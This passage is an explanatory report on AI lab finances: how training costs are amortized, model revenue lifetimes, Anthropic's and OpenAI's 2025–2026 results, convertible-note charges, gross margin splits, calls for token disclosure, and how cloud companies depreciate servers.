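The GPT-5 estimate depends on which research costs count as GPT-5's. The $5 billion covers all of OpenAI's research in those four months, including work that would help later models. GPT-5 would have covered its share if no more than 40% of the $5 billion belonged to it. But the estimate excludes earlier research that contributed to GPT-5, such as the work on o1 and o3. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can't be divided cleanly.

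They also checked whether the result changed if GPT-5.2, the December replacement, counted as part of the same model family. Including it raised gross profit to about $4 billion by early March 2026, but it also raised the development cost to more than $7 billion, so the family had still not broken even. They thought it might with about three more months of sales.

The final training run accounts for less than half of a lab's spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that the rest goes partly into generating training data and training models that the lab never releases. A lab could make almost any model look profitable by counting only the cost of its final run, or unprofitable by including all the research that came before it.

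*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. It estimates lifetime revenue for ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic or similar closed developers, and assumes that 60% remained after the cost of serving customers. On that basis, the median model earned 2.6 times the cost of its final training run, but results ranged from 0.1 to 28 times and most of the cost estimates were uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year, so a typical model could repay its final run more than twice over without covering its share of the research.

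### How long a model earns revenue

A trained model doesn't wear out, so its earning life depends on when customers leave for something better. Zhang and colleagues measured this with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. They followed 62 models that were among the most capable on sale at launch. Counting from its fourth week on sale, the median model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival labs took roughly four-fifths of the lost share.

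A leading model's share of usage halved in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation.

A model's revenue can hold steady even as its share of total revenue falls. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of the year earned almost as many dollars as at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the big labs. At the labs' own rate of revenue growth, a model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% over the year. That range is the better guide for amortization, since a lab has to recover its cost in dollars.

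OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the figures probably overstate how fast labs lose large businesses that have built a particular model into their systems. But in consumer apps, a lab usually moves its users to a new model on the day it launches, so an old model's revenue may disappear at least as quickly as on OpenRouter.

The date a lab shuts down a model is a poor measure of how long the model earns substantial revenue. Labs stopped serving models a median of 16 months after release. They typically gave notice after 11 months, when a model had already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. If the lab in Amodei's example amortized its $10 billion model evenly over 16 months, it would still have $3.1 billion on its balance sheet after 11 months, but only $2.4 billion of revenue left to earn if the model's revenue followed the OpenRouter pattern.

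A single useful life may not suit all of the spending. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an individual model from the methods, data and other know-how that a lab carries into its next models. They estimate that a lab's lead over its rivals shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single model loses its share. No lab discloses how its spending is split between the model and the know-how.

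The useful life a lab assumes for its research computing can turn a loss into a profit. Estimates for OpenAI in 2025 imply that revenue minus inference costs was about $3.6 billion, and that research computing cost $8.3 billion. Before staff and other costs, expensing the research computing gives a loss of about $4.7 billion. Depreciating all of it as fast as models lose their share gives a loss of $3.2 billion, and using the slower rate that US national accounts apply to software gives a profit of $0.6 billion.

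### The need to keep training

Patel's more basic objection to the model-by-model view was that a lab that stopped training would be profitable for about two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. If he is right, training the next model is a cost of staying in business, and leaving it out overstates what the business earns.

The OpenRouter data supports the objection, though it suggests a slightly slower decline. In Zhang and colleagues' demand model, a leading lab that stopped releasing models while its rivals kept improving would lose half its share in about four months. The lab would mostly lose customers rather than cut prices, since labs rarely change a model's price after launch. Anthropic also treats continued progress as essential. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to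 improve its own AI.

Amodei agreed that labs have to keep training, but replied that the cost can't keep multiplying, because at some point it would outgrow the economy. Once each model costs about as much as the last, the revenue from one can pay for the next. He expects a few large labs to survive, as in cloud computing, because entering the market is expensive. He argued that prices would stay high enough to leave a profit because there would be few competitors and their models would differ.

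His reply is plausible about training costs but less certain about revenue. Patel pointed out that customers pay extra for a leading model only while it is better than the alternatives. A lab might therefore have to keep improving its models indefinitely, even on a fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every lab selling closed models stopped improving them, while models that anyone can download kept improving, each lab would lose about 40% of its share a year to the downloadable models.

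The last year of the four-year example assumes Amodei is right that training costs level off at $10 billion and that each model still earns $20 billion. If competition cut that revenue to $8 billion a model, the lab would lose $2 billion a year under either method.

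## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts show

A lab that expenses its training costs makes a profit only if today's revenue covers the cost of the next model. Anthropic reported its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue rose 144% and its computing costs rose 64%. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company made a loss again in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47% and computing costs rose 77%. OpenAI has lower revenue and much larger losses than Anthropic.

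### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's October prospectus covered results up to June 2026, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. Auditors have checked the 2025 figures but not those for 2026. The table takes the filing's figures from Sacra, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and Parekh's newsletter post on the prospectus, *AI* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

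| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | about 7.3 | a loss of more than 2.7 | −7.7 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | – |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 | – |
| First half 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | −0.7 | −80.7 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | −23.3 |

Two of the 2025 entries are calculations. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of that year, and its ratio of revenue to computing cost implies about $3.0 billion more in the fourth quarter. Computing alone therefore exceeded revenue by about $2.7 billion, and wages and other costs made the operating loss larger. The 2025 net loss may leave out a charge on convertible notes, because Parekh compares it with a first-half loss that leaves out such a charge.

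Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew nearly fifteenfold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while its computing costs grew fourfold.

### From profit to loss in one quarter

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The next table divides its costs, in billions of dollars, into three parts. The staff costs come from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

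| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.56 | 16.96 | +5.40 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 5.56 | 9.86 | +4.31 |
| Staff | 1.86 | 1.71 | −0.15 |
| All other costs | 3.17 | 5.95 | +2.78 |
| Operating result | 0.97 | −0.57 | −1.54 |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. The donation charge accounts for most of the rise in "all other costs".

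Anthropic would have made a profit if either item had been absent. Without the donation charge, its operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter. If computing had stayed at 48% of revenue instead of rising to 58%, it would have cost $1.7 billion less, and Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.1 billion even after the donations.

The $5.0 billion is the full cost of short-term computing, about half of the quarter's total, not just the premium for buying at short notice. Anthropic said only that this computing costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A 13% premium would account for the entire $567 million loss.

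Anthropic has to pay its suppliers cash for short-term computing. It covers the donations with shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stakes but uses no cash.

Lower prices also reduced profit. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is slightly more than the operating loss. The actual loss of revenue was probably smaller, because some customers would have bought less at the old prices.

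### OpenAI's results

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025, according to the audited accounts that Zitron reported. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, and its net loss came to $60.4 billion.

Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs. About 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank.

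OpenAI has given its investors more recent figures. Its revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to an investor document seen by The Wall Street Journal and described by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Because revenue grew faster, the loss fell as a share of revenue, from 150% to 109%.

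OpenAI's adjusted operating loss leaves out the shares it gives employees as pay. These cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, and including them raises that quarter's loss from $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion. The adjusted figure is easy to mistake for the official one. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), for example, gives the $10.9 billion simply as OpenAI's operating losses. Even on the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $21.0 billion in those two quarters, about as much as its full operating loss for 2025.

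The same adjustment allows a rough comparison of the two labs. In the third quarter, after deducting stock pay but before Anthropic's donation charge, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion, and OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10.0 billion. Accounting rules can't explain a gap that large, since both labs are US companies that follow the same rules and appear to expense their training costs. OpenAI spends far more relative to its sales, though its published totals don't show how much of that spending goes into future models.

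### Why net losses are so much larger

Both labs have raised money through convertible notes. A lab that records these notes at their current value must increase the recorded debt whenever its shares become more valuable, and deduct that increase from net profit.

Suppose an investor lends a lab $10 million through a note that will turn into 100,000 shares, when each share is worth $100. A year later each share is worth $250, so the lab raises the debt on its balance sheet to $25 million, the value of the shares it owes, and records a loss of $15 million. If the share price then falls to $200, the lab records a gain of $5 million. When the note turns into shares, the debt moves into shareholders' equity and the yearly adjustments stop. The lab never pays out the $15 million it recorded as a loss.

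A lab whose prospects improve can therefore report a larger net loss. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, according to Sacra. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded a charge of $72.4 billion on its notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion on agreements to sell further notes. Together these charges slightly exceeded its net loss of $80.7 billion. In the third quarter, the charge on notes and similar instruments made up $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss.

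OpenAI's 2025 accounts have the same pattern. Its net loss was $39.5 billion larger than its operating loss, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference to the rising value of OpenAI's convertible and preferred instruments.

Investors record gains when a lab's value rises. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic notes between 2023 and 2025, and these are converting into preferred shares. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its holdings in private companies by $12.3 billion, mostly because of its Anthropic shares.

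According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's notes had in effect already become shares. The charge still measures a real effect on the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of a more valuable company because noteholders will receive shares worth far more than the money they put in.

Some items outside operating profit raise net profit instead. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion of interest on its cash and investments in the first nine months of 2026, more than its operating loss of $1.3 billion. A lab that has just raised a lot of money can therefore earn enough interest to hide an operating loss.

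### Dividing computing between customers and research

Investors use gross margin, which is gross profit as a share of revenue, to judge whether more sales will eventually pay for research and other costs. An AI lab's gross margin depends heavily on how much of its computing spending it counts as a cost of revenue rather than as research.

Anthropic doesn't publish the split, so the next table applies three possible splits to its third-quarter figures, on the assumption that computing was its only direct cost. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

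| Computing counted as serving customers | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Research and other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 85% | 15.1 | −0.57 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 71% | 12.6 | −0.57 |
| 100% | 9.9 | 42% | 7.7 | −0.57 |

Moving computing costs from one category to the other changes the gross margin by up to 43 percentage points but leaves the operating loss at $567 million, because both categories reduce operating profit.

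Some computing is hard to classify. Suppose a lab reserves 1,000 servers to handle the afternoon peak in customer demand, and its researchers use the idle ones at night. If customers account for 60% of the hours used and the lab divides the cost by hours, 60% of it is a cost of revenue. But the lab would have needed all 1,000 servers for its customers even if it did no research, which is an argument for counting the full amount as a cost of revenue.

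Free users raise a similar problem. A lab might treat the cost of answering them as marketing, because some will later subscribe. That argument became weaker for OpenAI in February 2026, when it began showing ads in ChatGPT. Users who see ads bring in revenue, so the cost of answering them looks more like a cost of revenue.

A lab that wants a high gross margin has a reason to classify ambiguous computing costs as research or marketing. Comparing two labs' gross margins can therefore be misleading unless both explain how they divide their computing costs. Operating margins avoid this problem, but they combine the cost of current sales with investment in future models.

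### What an 85% margin leaves out

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter by Palazzolo in The Information, drew attention to a margin far above Anthropic's operating margin, which was 8% in its best quarter.

The 85% margin can't include all of Anthropic's computing costs. Even in the second quarter of 2026, when those costs were lowest relative to revenue, they took 48% of it, which alone would reduce the margin to 52%. An 85% margin on that quarter's revenue would allow for only $1.7 billion of costs, but Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and $10.6 billion in total. The margin would therefore leave out at least $3.8 billion of computing costs, more than two-thirds of them, and nearly all spending on staff, sales and administration.

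Most of the missing computing is probably research and training, because a margin this high makes sense only as the return on serving customers with an existing model. If so, the margin suggests that extra sales bring in far more than they cost to deliver, contrary to the view that labs lose money on every request. But it can't show that Anthropic earns back what it spends on developing models, because it leaves that spending out.

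Before Anthropic published its accounts, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) used information about Anthropic's computing to estimate that its second-quarter gross margin was about 44%. That now looks low if computing is the main direct cost, because 52% of revenue was left after subtracting all computing costs, including those for research. The estimate could still be right if Anthropic has large direct costs besides computing, such as fees to the cloud companies that resell its models. The gap between 44% and 85% shows how little outsiders can tell about the cost of serving a customer.

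### Adjusted profit and "compute efficiency"

Anthropic publishes two measures of its own alongside the official results. One of them, adjusted operating income, excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives adjusted operating income and the cash figures for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's result for those six months ranges from a $3.9 billion surplus to an $80.7 billion loss, depending on the measure.

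| Measure, first half of 2026 | Result, $ billions | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 3.9 | Pay in shares, changes in the notes' value, purchases of equipment |
| Free cash flow | 3.4 | Pay in shares, changes in the notes' value |
| Adjusted operating income | 1.6 | Pay in shares, charitable contributions in shares, interest, changes in the notes' value |
| Operating result | −0.7 | Interest, changes in the notes' value |
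| Net result | −80.7 | None |

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its operations brought in cash. Operating cash flow is a good test of whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but it leaves out part of what the company pays its staff.

In the third quarter, the adjustments turned an operating loss of $0.57 billion into an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion by excluding $1.1 billion of share-based pay and the $2.0 billion donation charge. The official result went from a profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars, but the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Profitability relative to sales therefore fell on both the official and the adjusted figures.

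The case for leaving out the donation charge is fairly good, because the charge doesn't pay for computing or research and it distorts the comparison between the two quarters. Leaving out pay in shares is harder to defend. It made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter, and without it the company would probably have to offer researchers more cash. Leaving it out makes an even bigger improvement to how OpenAI's results look, since pay in shares came to 26% of OpenAI's revenue in that quarter, compared with about 6% at Anthropic.

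Anthropic's second measure, "compute efficiency", is revenue divided by computing and infrastructure expense. It rose from 0.69 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second, then fell to 1.72 in the third.

A ratio above 1 doesn't mean a lab is profitable, because the lab also has to pay for staff, sales and other expenses. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic had a ratio of about 1.4 and an operating loss of $1.7 billion. In the third quarter its other costs, including donations, came to 45% of revenue, so it would have needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even.

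The ratio counts all computing, so it avoids having to divide computing between customers and research. But it compares a quarter's revenue with spending that partly pays for later models. If Anthropic had canceled $2 billion of training in the third quarter, its ratio would have risen from 1.72 to 2.16 without any improvement in its models or in the cost of running them. A falling ratio can mean that a lab is paying more for the same computing or that it is investing more in research. Expensive short-term contracts were at least part of the reason for the third-quarter decline.

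Labs also publish annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. It is not an accounting figure and can change quickly. Landymore reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave its annualized revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### The call for token and contract disclosure

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, want the SEC to ask Anthropic for more information. They argue that its filing will set a precedent for other labs that go public. They also expect ordinary shareholders to have little influence over Anthropic, because its seven founders will hold 50.1% of votes on general matters and an independent trust will choose four of the seven directors.

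Part of Strauss and O'Reilly's proposal concerns Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Anthropic discloses large future commitments to its suppliers, but not how much it currently pays each of these three companies or earns through each. When Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in November 2026, Anthropic also had not filed its contracts to buy computing from them. SEC rules already require a company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

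In May 2026, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If that contract mattered enough to SpaceX's investors for the SEC to ask, the case for disclosing Anthropic's largest contracts is at least as strong.

The other part of the proposal would need new rules. Labs bill most usage by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Strauss and O'Reilly want labs to report how many tokens they process for customers and their revenue and cost per token, using a common definition. Strauss and O'Reilly also want to know how much of a lab's contracted computing capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. They compare this with the SEC's requirement that oil and gas producers report their output, average prices and average production costs.

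Tokens are less uniform than barrels of oil. Anthropic charges $2 for a million tokens of input to its Sonnet 5.5 model and $50 for a million tokens of output from Fable 5.1, so its average revenue per token could fall just because customers moved to a cheaper model. Subscriptions, which bring in about a fifth of its revenue, have no price per token. Labs could solve much of this problem by reporting input and output separately for each group of models, but that detail would also help competitors. Parekh already expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's published margins in mind.

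Cost per token is the harder figure to standardize, because a lab must first decide how much of its computing served customers. If Anthropic counted 50% of its third-quarter computing as serving customers instead of 25%, its reported computing cost per token would double. A useful disclosure rule would have to specify what counts as a token and how labs treat shared servers, free users and idle capacity.

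## How cloud companies depreciate servers and have changed their estimates

Anthropic's suppliers record the depreciation on most of the chips it uses. Since 2020, the companies that own the largest data centers have repeatedly changed their estimates of how long they will use such equipment, nearly always lengthening them.

### The formula and a growing fleet

These companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

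yearly depreciation = (cost − residual value) ÷ useful life

For the $60,000 server in the earlier examples, this gives $10,000 a year in depreciation. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported capital expenditure of $41 billion for one quarter. Roughly two-thirds of that, or about $27 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. These assets would add about $4.6 billion to yearly depreciation if Microsoft depreciated them all over six years, or $5.5 billion over five.

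Depreciation builds up as a company adds servers. In the next table, a company buys $20 billion of servers in the first year, $40 billion in the second and $80 billion in each later year. It records a full year's depreciation on servers in the year it buys them, and expects them to have no residual value. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Purchases | Depreciation, six-year life | Depreciation, five-year life | Depreciation, three-year life |
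|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 36.7 | 44.0 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 80 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 80 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| 7 | 80 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

In the third year the company pays $80 billion for servers. If it depreciates its servers over six years, it deducts only $23.3 billion from that year's profit, half what it would deduct if it depreciated them over three.

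By the eighth year, the useful life no longer affects the yearly charge. With a six-year life, the company charges a sixth of the cost of each of six $80 billion batches of servers. With a three-year life, it charges a third of the cost of each of three batches, so depreciation equals spending either way. If purchases instead kept doubling every year, depreciation would settle at about a third of that year's spending with a six-year life and 58% with a three-year life.

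Steady spending doesn't reverse the extra profit the company reported earlier under the longer life. At the end of the eighth year, its servers have a book value of $200 billion with a six-year life and $80 billion with a three-year life. The $120 billion difference is depreciation that the company would already have charged under the three-year life but has yet to charge under the six-year life. If it stopped buying servers, it would have five more years of charges under the six-year life, but only two under the three-year life.

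### How a changed estimate works

When a company changes an asset's useful life, it spreads the remaining book value over the years that are left. The $60,000 server, depreciated over six years, has a book value of $40,000 after two years. If the company then cuts the total life to four years, it charges that $40,000 over the remaining two years, so yearly depreciation doubles from $10,000 to $20,000.

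The company doesn't restate its profit for the first two years, although a four-year life would have lowered it by $5,000 a year. Under US rules, a new useful life is a change in estimate, not the correction of an error, according to a National Law Review article on chip depreciation. Managers are supposed to revise a useful life when new information changes how long they expect to use the equipment.

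Depreciation in later years therefore makes up for any excess or shortfall in earlier years. Suppose the company in the fleet example changes its estimate at the start of the fourth year. The next table shows that year's depreciation on the $140 billion of servers it bought in the first three years, excluding new purchases.

| Useful life | Depreciation in year 4, $ billions |
|---|---|
| Six years from the start | 23.3 |
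| Four years from the start | 35.0 |
| Cut from six years to four | 45.6 |
| Extended from four years to six | 18.7 |

A company that extends the life from four years to six charges $18.7 billion in depreciation, $4.7 billion less than if it had used six years all along. It charged more in the first three years, so it has less cost left to spread. An extension therefore temporarily raises profit above its normal level under the longer life, even if the new life is correct. A cut does the opposite, making profit in the following years lower than it would normally be under the shorter life.

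### The changes since 2020

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all extended the useful lives of their servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to the technology analyst firm theCUBE Research. The table lists the main changes and their first-year effects in billions of dollars.

| Company | Effective | Equipment and useful life | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers, 3 to 4 years | Depreciation down 2.7 |
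| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers, 4 to 5 years; networking, 5 to 6 | Operating profit up 3.1 (forecast) |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers, 5 to 6 years | Depreciation down 3.2 |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking, 6 to 5 years | Depreciation up 1.4 |
| Microsoft | July 2020 | Servers and networking, to 4 years | Operating profit up |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and networking, 4 to 6 years | Operating profit up 3.7 (forecast) |
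| Microsoft | July 2026 | Data centers and offices, 15 to 25 years | Minimal |
| Alphabet | January 2021 | Servers, 3 to 4 years | Depreciation down |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers, 4 to 6 years | Depreciation down 3.9 |
| Meta | 2022, in two steps | Servers, 4 to 5 years | Depreciation down about 0.9 |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and networking, to 5.5 years | Depreciation down 2.9 |
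| Oracle | June 2024 | Servers and networking, 5 to 6 years | Operating expenses down 0.7 |
| CoreWeave | 2023 | Servers, to 6 years | Small, since it then owned few servers |

The companies mostly gave engineering reasons for extending their servers' estimated useful lives. Amazon's *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures* for 2020 attributes that year's extension to "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs". Amazon based its 2022 change on a study of how long its equipment lasted, according to the filing text that CapEdge republishes. The 2024 figure comes from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

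The technology news site The Stack reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed its change in estimate to software that let the company run its servers and networks more efficiently. Oracle said only that it had completed an assessment of useful lives, according to a passage quoted in the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Oracle's change in estimate raised its net income by $573 million.

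Longer estimated server lives can raise gross profit as well as operating profit. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY23 Q4* lists the 2022 change in estimate among the reasons gross profit rose 8% while revenue rose 7%.

The amounts in the table can't be added up to show how much profit has increased since 2020 because of longer useful lives. Each amount covers one year, some are forecasts, and an extension's first-year effect includes the temporary lift to profit. The amounts also cover different equipment at different companies, which matters most for the two changes of January 2025.

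### Amazon and Meta in early 2025

Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five on January 1, 2025. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year attribute the change to faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning".

On January 29, Meta announced that it was lengthening the estimated useful life of most of its servers and network assets to five and a half years, from four to five. The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) put the expected saving at almost 4% of Meta's estimated pre-tax profit for the year.

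The two decisions brought Amazon's and Meta's estimates closer together. Amazon had been depreciating servers over six years, at least a year longer than Meta. Afterward, Amazon used five years for some equipment and six for the rest, while Meta used five and a half. The companies moved in opposite directions partly because they started from different estimates. Cooper notes that some commentators instead take the decisions as proof that managers can pick whatever useful life suits their profits.

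The dollar effects aren't directly comparable because only some of them include equipment bought during 2025. Amazon first forecast that its change would reduce 2025 operating profit by about $0.7 billion, counting only equipment it already owned, according to the annual report on CapEdge. The change eventually increased depreciation by $1.4 billion, a higher figure because it also counts equipment Amazon bought during 2025. Meta's saving was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to its net income. Meta's figures cover only assets in service at the end of 2024, according to the filing quoted by the financial research company Hudson Labs, so they exclude any saving on servers installed during 2025.

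Amazon's change was also small relative to its fleet. The servers and networking equipment it owned at the end of 2025 had cost $172.5 billion, according to the property note in its accounts (Amazon, 2026). Assuming no residual value, yearly depreciation on that sum would be $28.7 billion over six years and $34.5 billion over five. The actual difference in depreciation is smaller because the $172.5 billion includes fully depreciated equipment that Amazon still owns.

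In late 2024, Amazon also decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, and it recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the fourth quarter. Accelerated depreciation means expensing an asset's remaining book value by its new, earlier retirement date. If a company decides to scrap the two-year-old server in three months and expects to get nothing for it, the company expenses the remaining $40,000 over those three months.

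The $920 million charge reduced profit in 2024, so it isn't part of the $1.4 billion increase for 2025, and the later figure alone would understate what Amazon's review of its equipment cost. Cooper cautions that the charge doesn't prove Amazon's earlier estimates were wrong. A company can have good reasons to replace a server it had reasonably expected to keep.

### Microsoft's 2026 change

The most prominent change of 2026 was to the useful life of buildings. Microsoft extended it from 15 years to 25 for its data center and office buildings, starting in July, and said this reflected its operating history and expected use. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the change to raise operating profit only minimally over the following fiscal year.

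The change had a much larger effect on reported capital expenditure. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's life is a finance lease, which is treated much like a purchase. A shorter lease is an operating lease, which is treated more like rent. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if that life is 15 years, but only 60% of it if the life is 25 years. Microsoft includes finance leases in capital expenditure, but not operating leases.

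Microsoft therefore lowered its forecast of 2026 capital expenditure from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although Fortune points out that it hadn't cut its actual spending. An investor comparing the new forecast with earlier ones could mistake the 8% drop for a slowdown in building.

Microsoft used useful lives of two to six years for servers and network equipment in fiscal 2026, as it had in the previous two years, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Investors can learn little about AI chips from such a wide range, especially since it doesn't show which equipment gets which life. Depreciation on a $60,000 server would be $30,000 a year over two years and $10,000 a year over six.

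### Equipment not yet in service

A company starts to depreciate a server when it is installed and ready to use, which can be long after the company pays for it. Until then, the full cost stays on the balance sheet. The fleet example left out this delay. If half of the third year's $80 billion of servers still lacked power or a finished building at year-end, that year's depreciation would be $16.7 billion instead of $23.3 billion, assuming a six-year life.

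Amazon reports assets that are not yet in service as "construction in progress". The total rose from $46.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $71.7 billion a year later. It includes unfinished buildings as well as equipment, so future depreciation is hard to predict. Depreciation would be $1.8 billion a year if everything in the total had a 40-year life, the longest Amazon uses for buildings, and $14.3 billion a year if everything had a five-year life.

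It makes sense to delay depreciation until a server is running, because idle equipment earns no revenue to set against its cost. But a chip can lose market value while it sits idle. If a server stands idle for a year and then runs for six, the company finishes depreciating it seven years after paying for it, even though newer chips were already competing with it before it was first used. Ordinary depreciation won't record a loss of value during the wait, though an impairment test could record a severe one.

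Companies have a strong commercial reason to shorten the time between delivery and operation, because faster installation brings in revenue sooner. Microsoft says that over its last fiscal year it cut this time by nearly half for new GPUs in its largest regions. Faster installation also starts depreciation sooner, so a company that clears a backlog of uninstalled servers can report a jump in depreciation without buying anything new.

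### One useful life for many parts

A single useful life for a whole server can hide differences in how long its parts last. The accelerators may be out of date after a few years, while the frame, power supply and cooling could serve several generations of chips.

IFRS requires a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately if the parts have different lives, a practice called componentization. US GAAP allows this but doesn't require it, and few companies do it, according to KPMG's *Accounting for PP&E under the IFRS component approach* (2017). Under US GAAP, companies usually estimate one life for the whole asset.

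Suppose $45,000 of the $60,000 server's cost is for accelerators that the company expects to replace after three years, and the other $15,000 is for parts that will last six. If the company depreciates them separately, it records an annual expense of $15,000 for the accelerators and $2,500 for the other parts, or $17,500 in total. Depreciating the whole server over six years would reduce the annual expense to $10,000.

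By the end of the third year, the company has charged $52,500 under the first method and $30,000 under the second. The $22,500 difference is the remaining book value of the accelerators it is about to remove, which it records as a loss under the second method when it replaces them. Total cost is the same under both methods, but the second overstates profit during the first three years.

The problem also affects buildings. A $100 million data center might have $60 million of electrical and cooling equipment that lasts 15 years and a $40 million shell that lasts 40. If the company depreciates them separately, it records $5 million of depreciation a year for the first 15 years, compared with $4 million a year if it gives the whole building a 25-year life.

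US companies do separate broad classes of asset. Amazon, for example, depreciates buildings over up to 40 years, heavy equipment over 10 to 13, and servers and networking equipment over five to six. The distortion comes from grouping assets with different useful lives within a class. A company could avoid much of it without separating the parts, by choosing a single useful life that allows for early replacement. For the $60,000 server, a life of about 3.4 years would give the same $17,500 yearly charge for the first three years.

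### Whether the rules matter more than the estimates

Cooper isn't persuaded that the useful lives hyperscalers assign to their servers are unreasonable, although he thinks investors should examine them closely. He thinks managers have a reason to be realistic, because if they choose too long a life, they will later have to explain either higher depreciation or a loss on equipment they retire early, as Amazon did with its $920 million charge.

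This check on managers has limits. Cooper himself observes that companies may exclude losses on disposal from their adjusted profit, so many investors won't see them. The losses can also come years after the higher profits, and by then a fast-growing company may be spending so much on new equipment that a loss on old servers is hardly noticeable.

He argues mainly that two accounting rules deserve more attention than managers' honesty. US companies don't have to depreciate parts separately, and a company that changes an estimate adjusts only future charges. Even with honest estimates, both rules can make depreciation a poor measure of the year's costs and a poor guide to future replacement spending.

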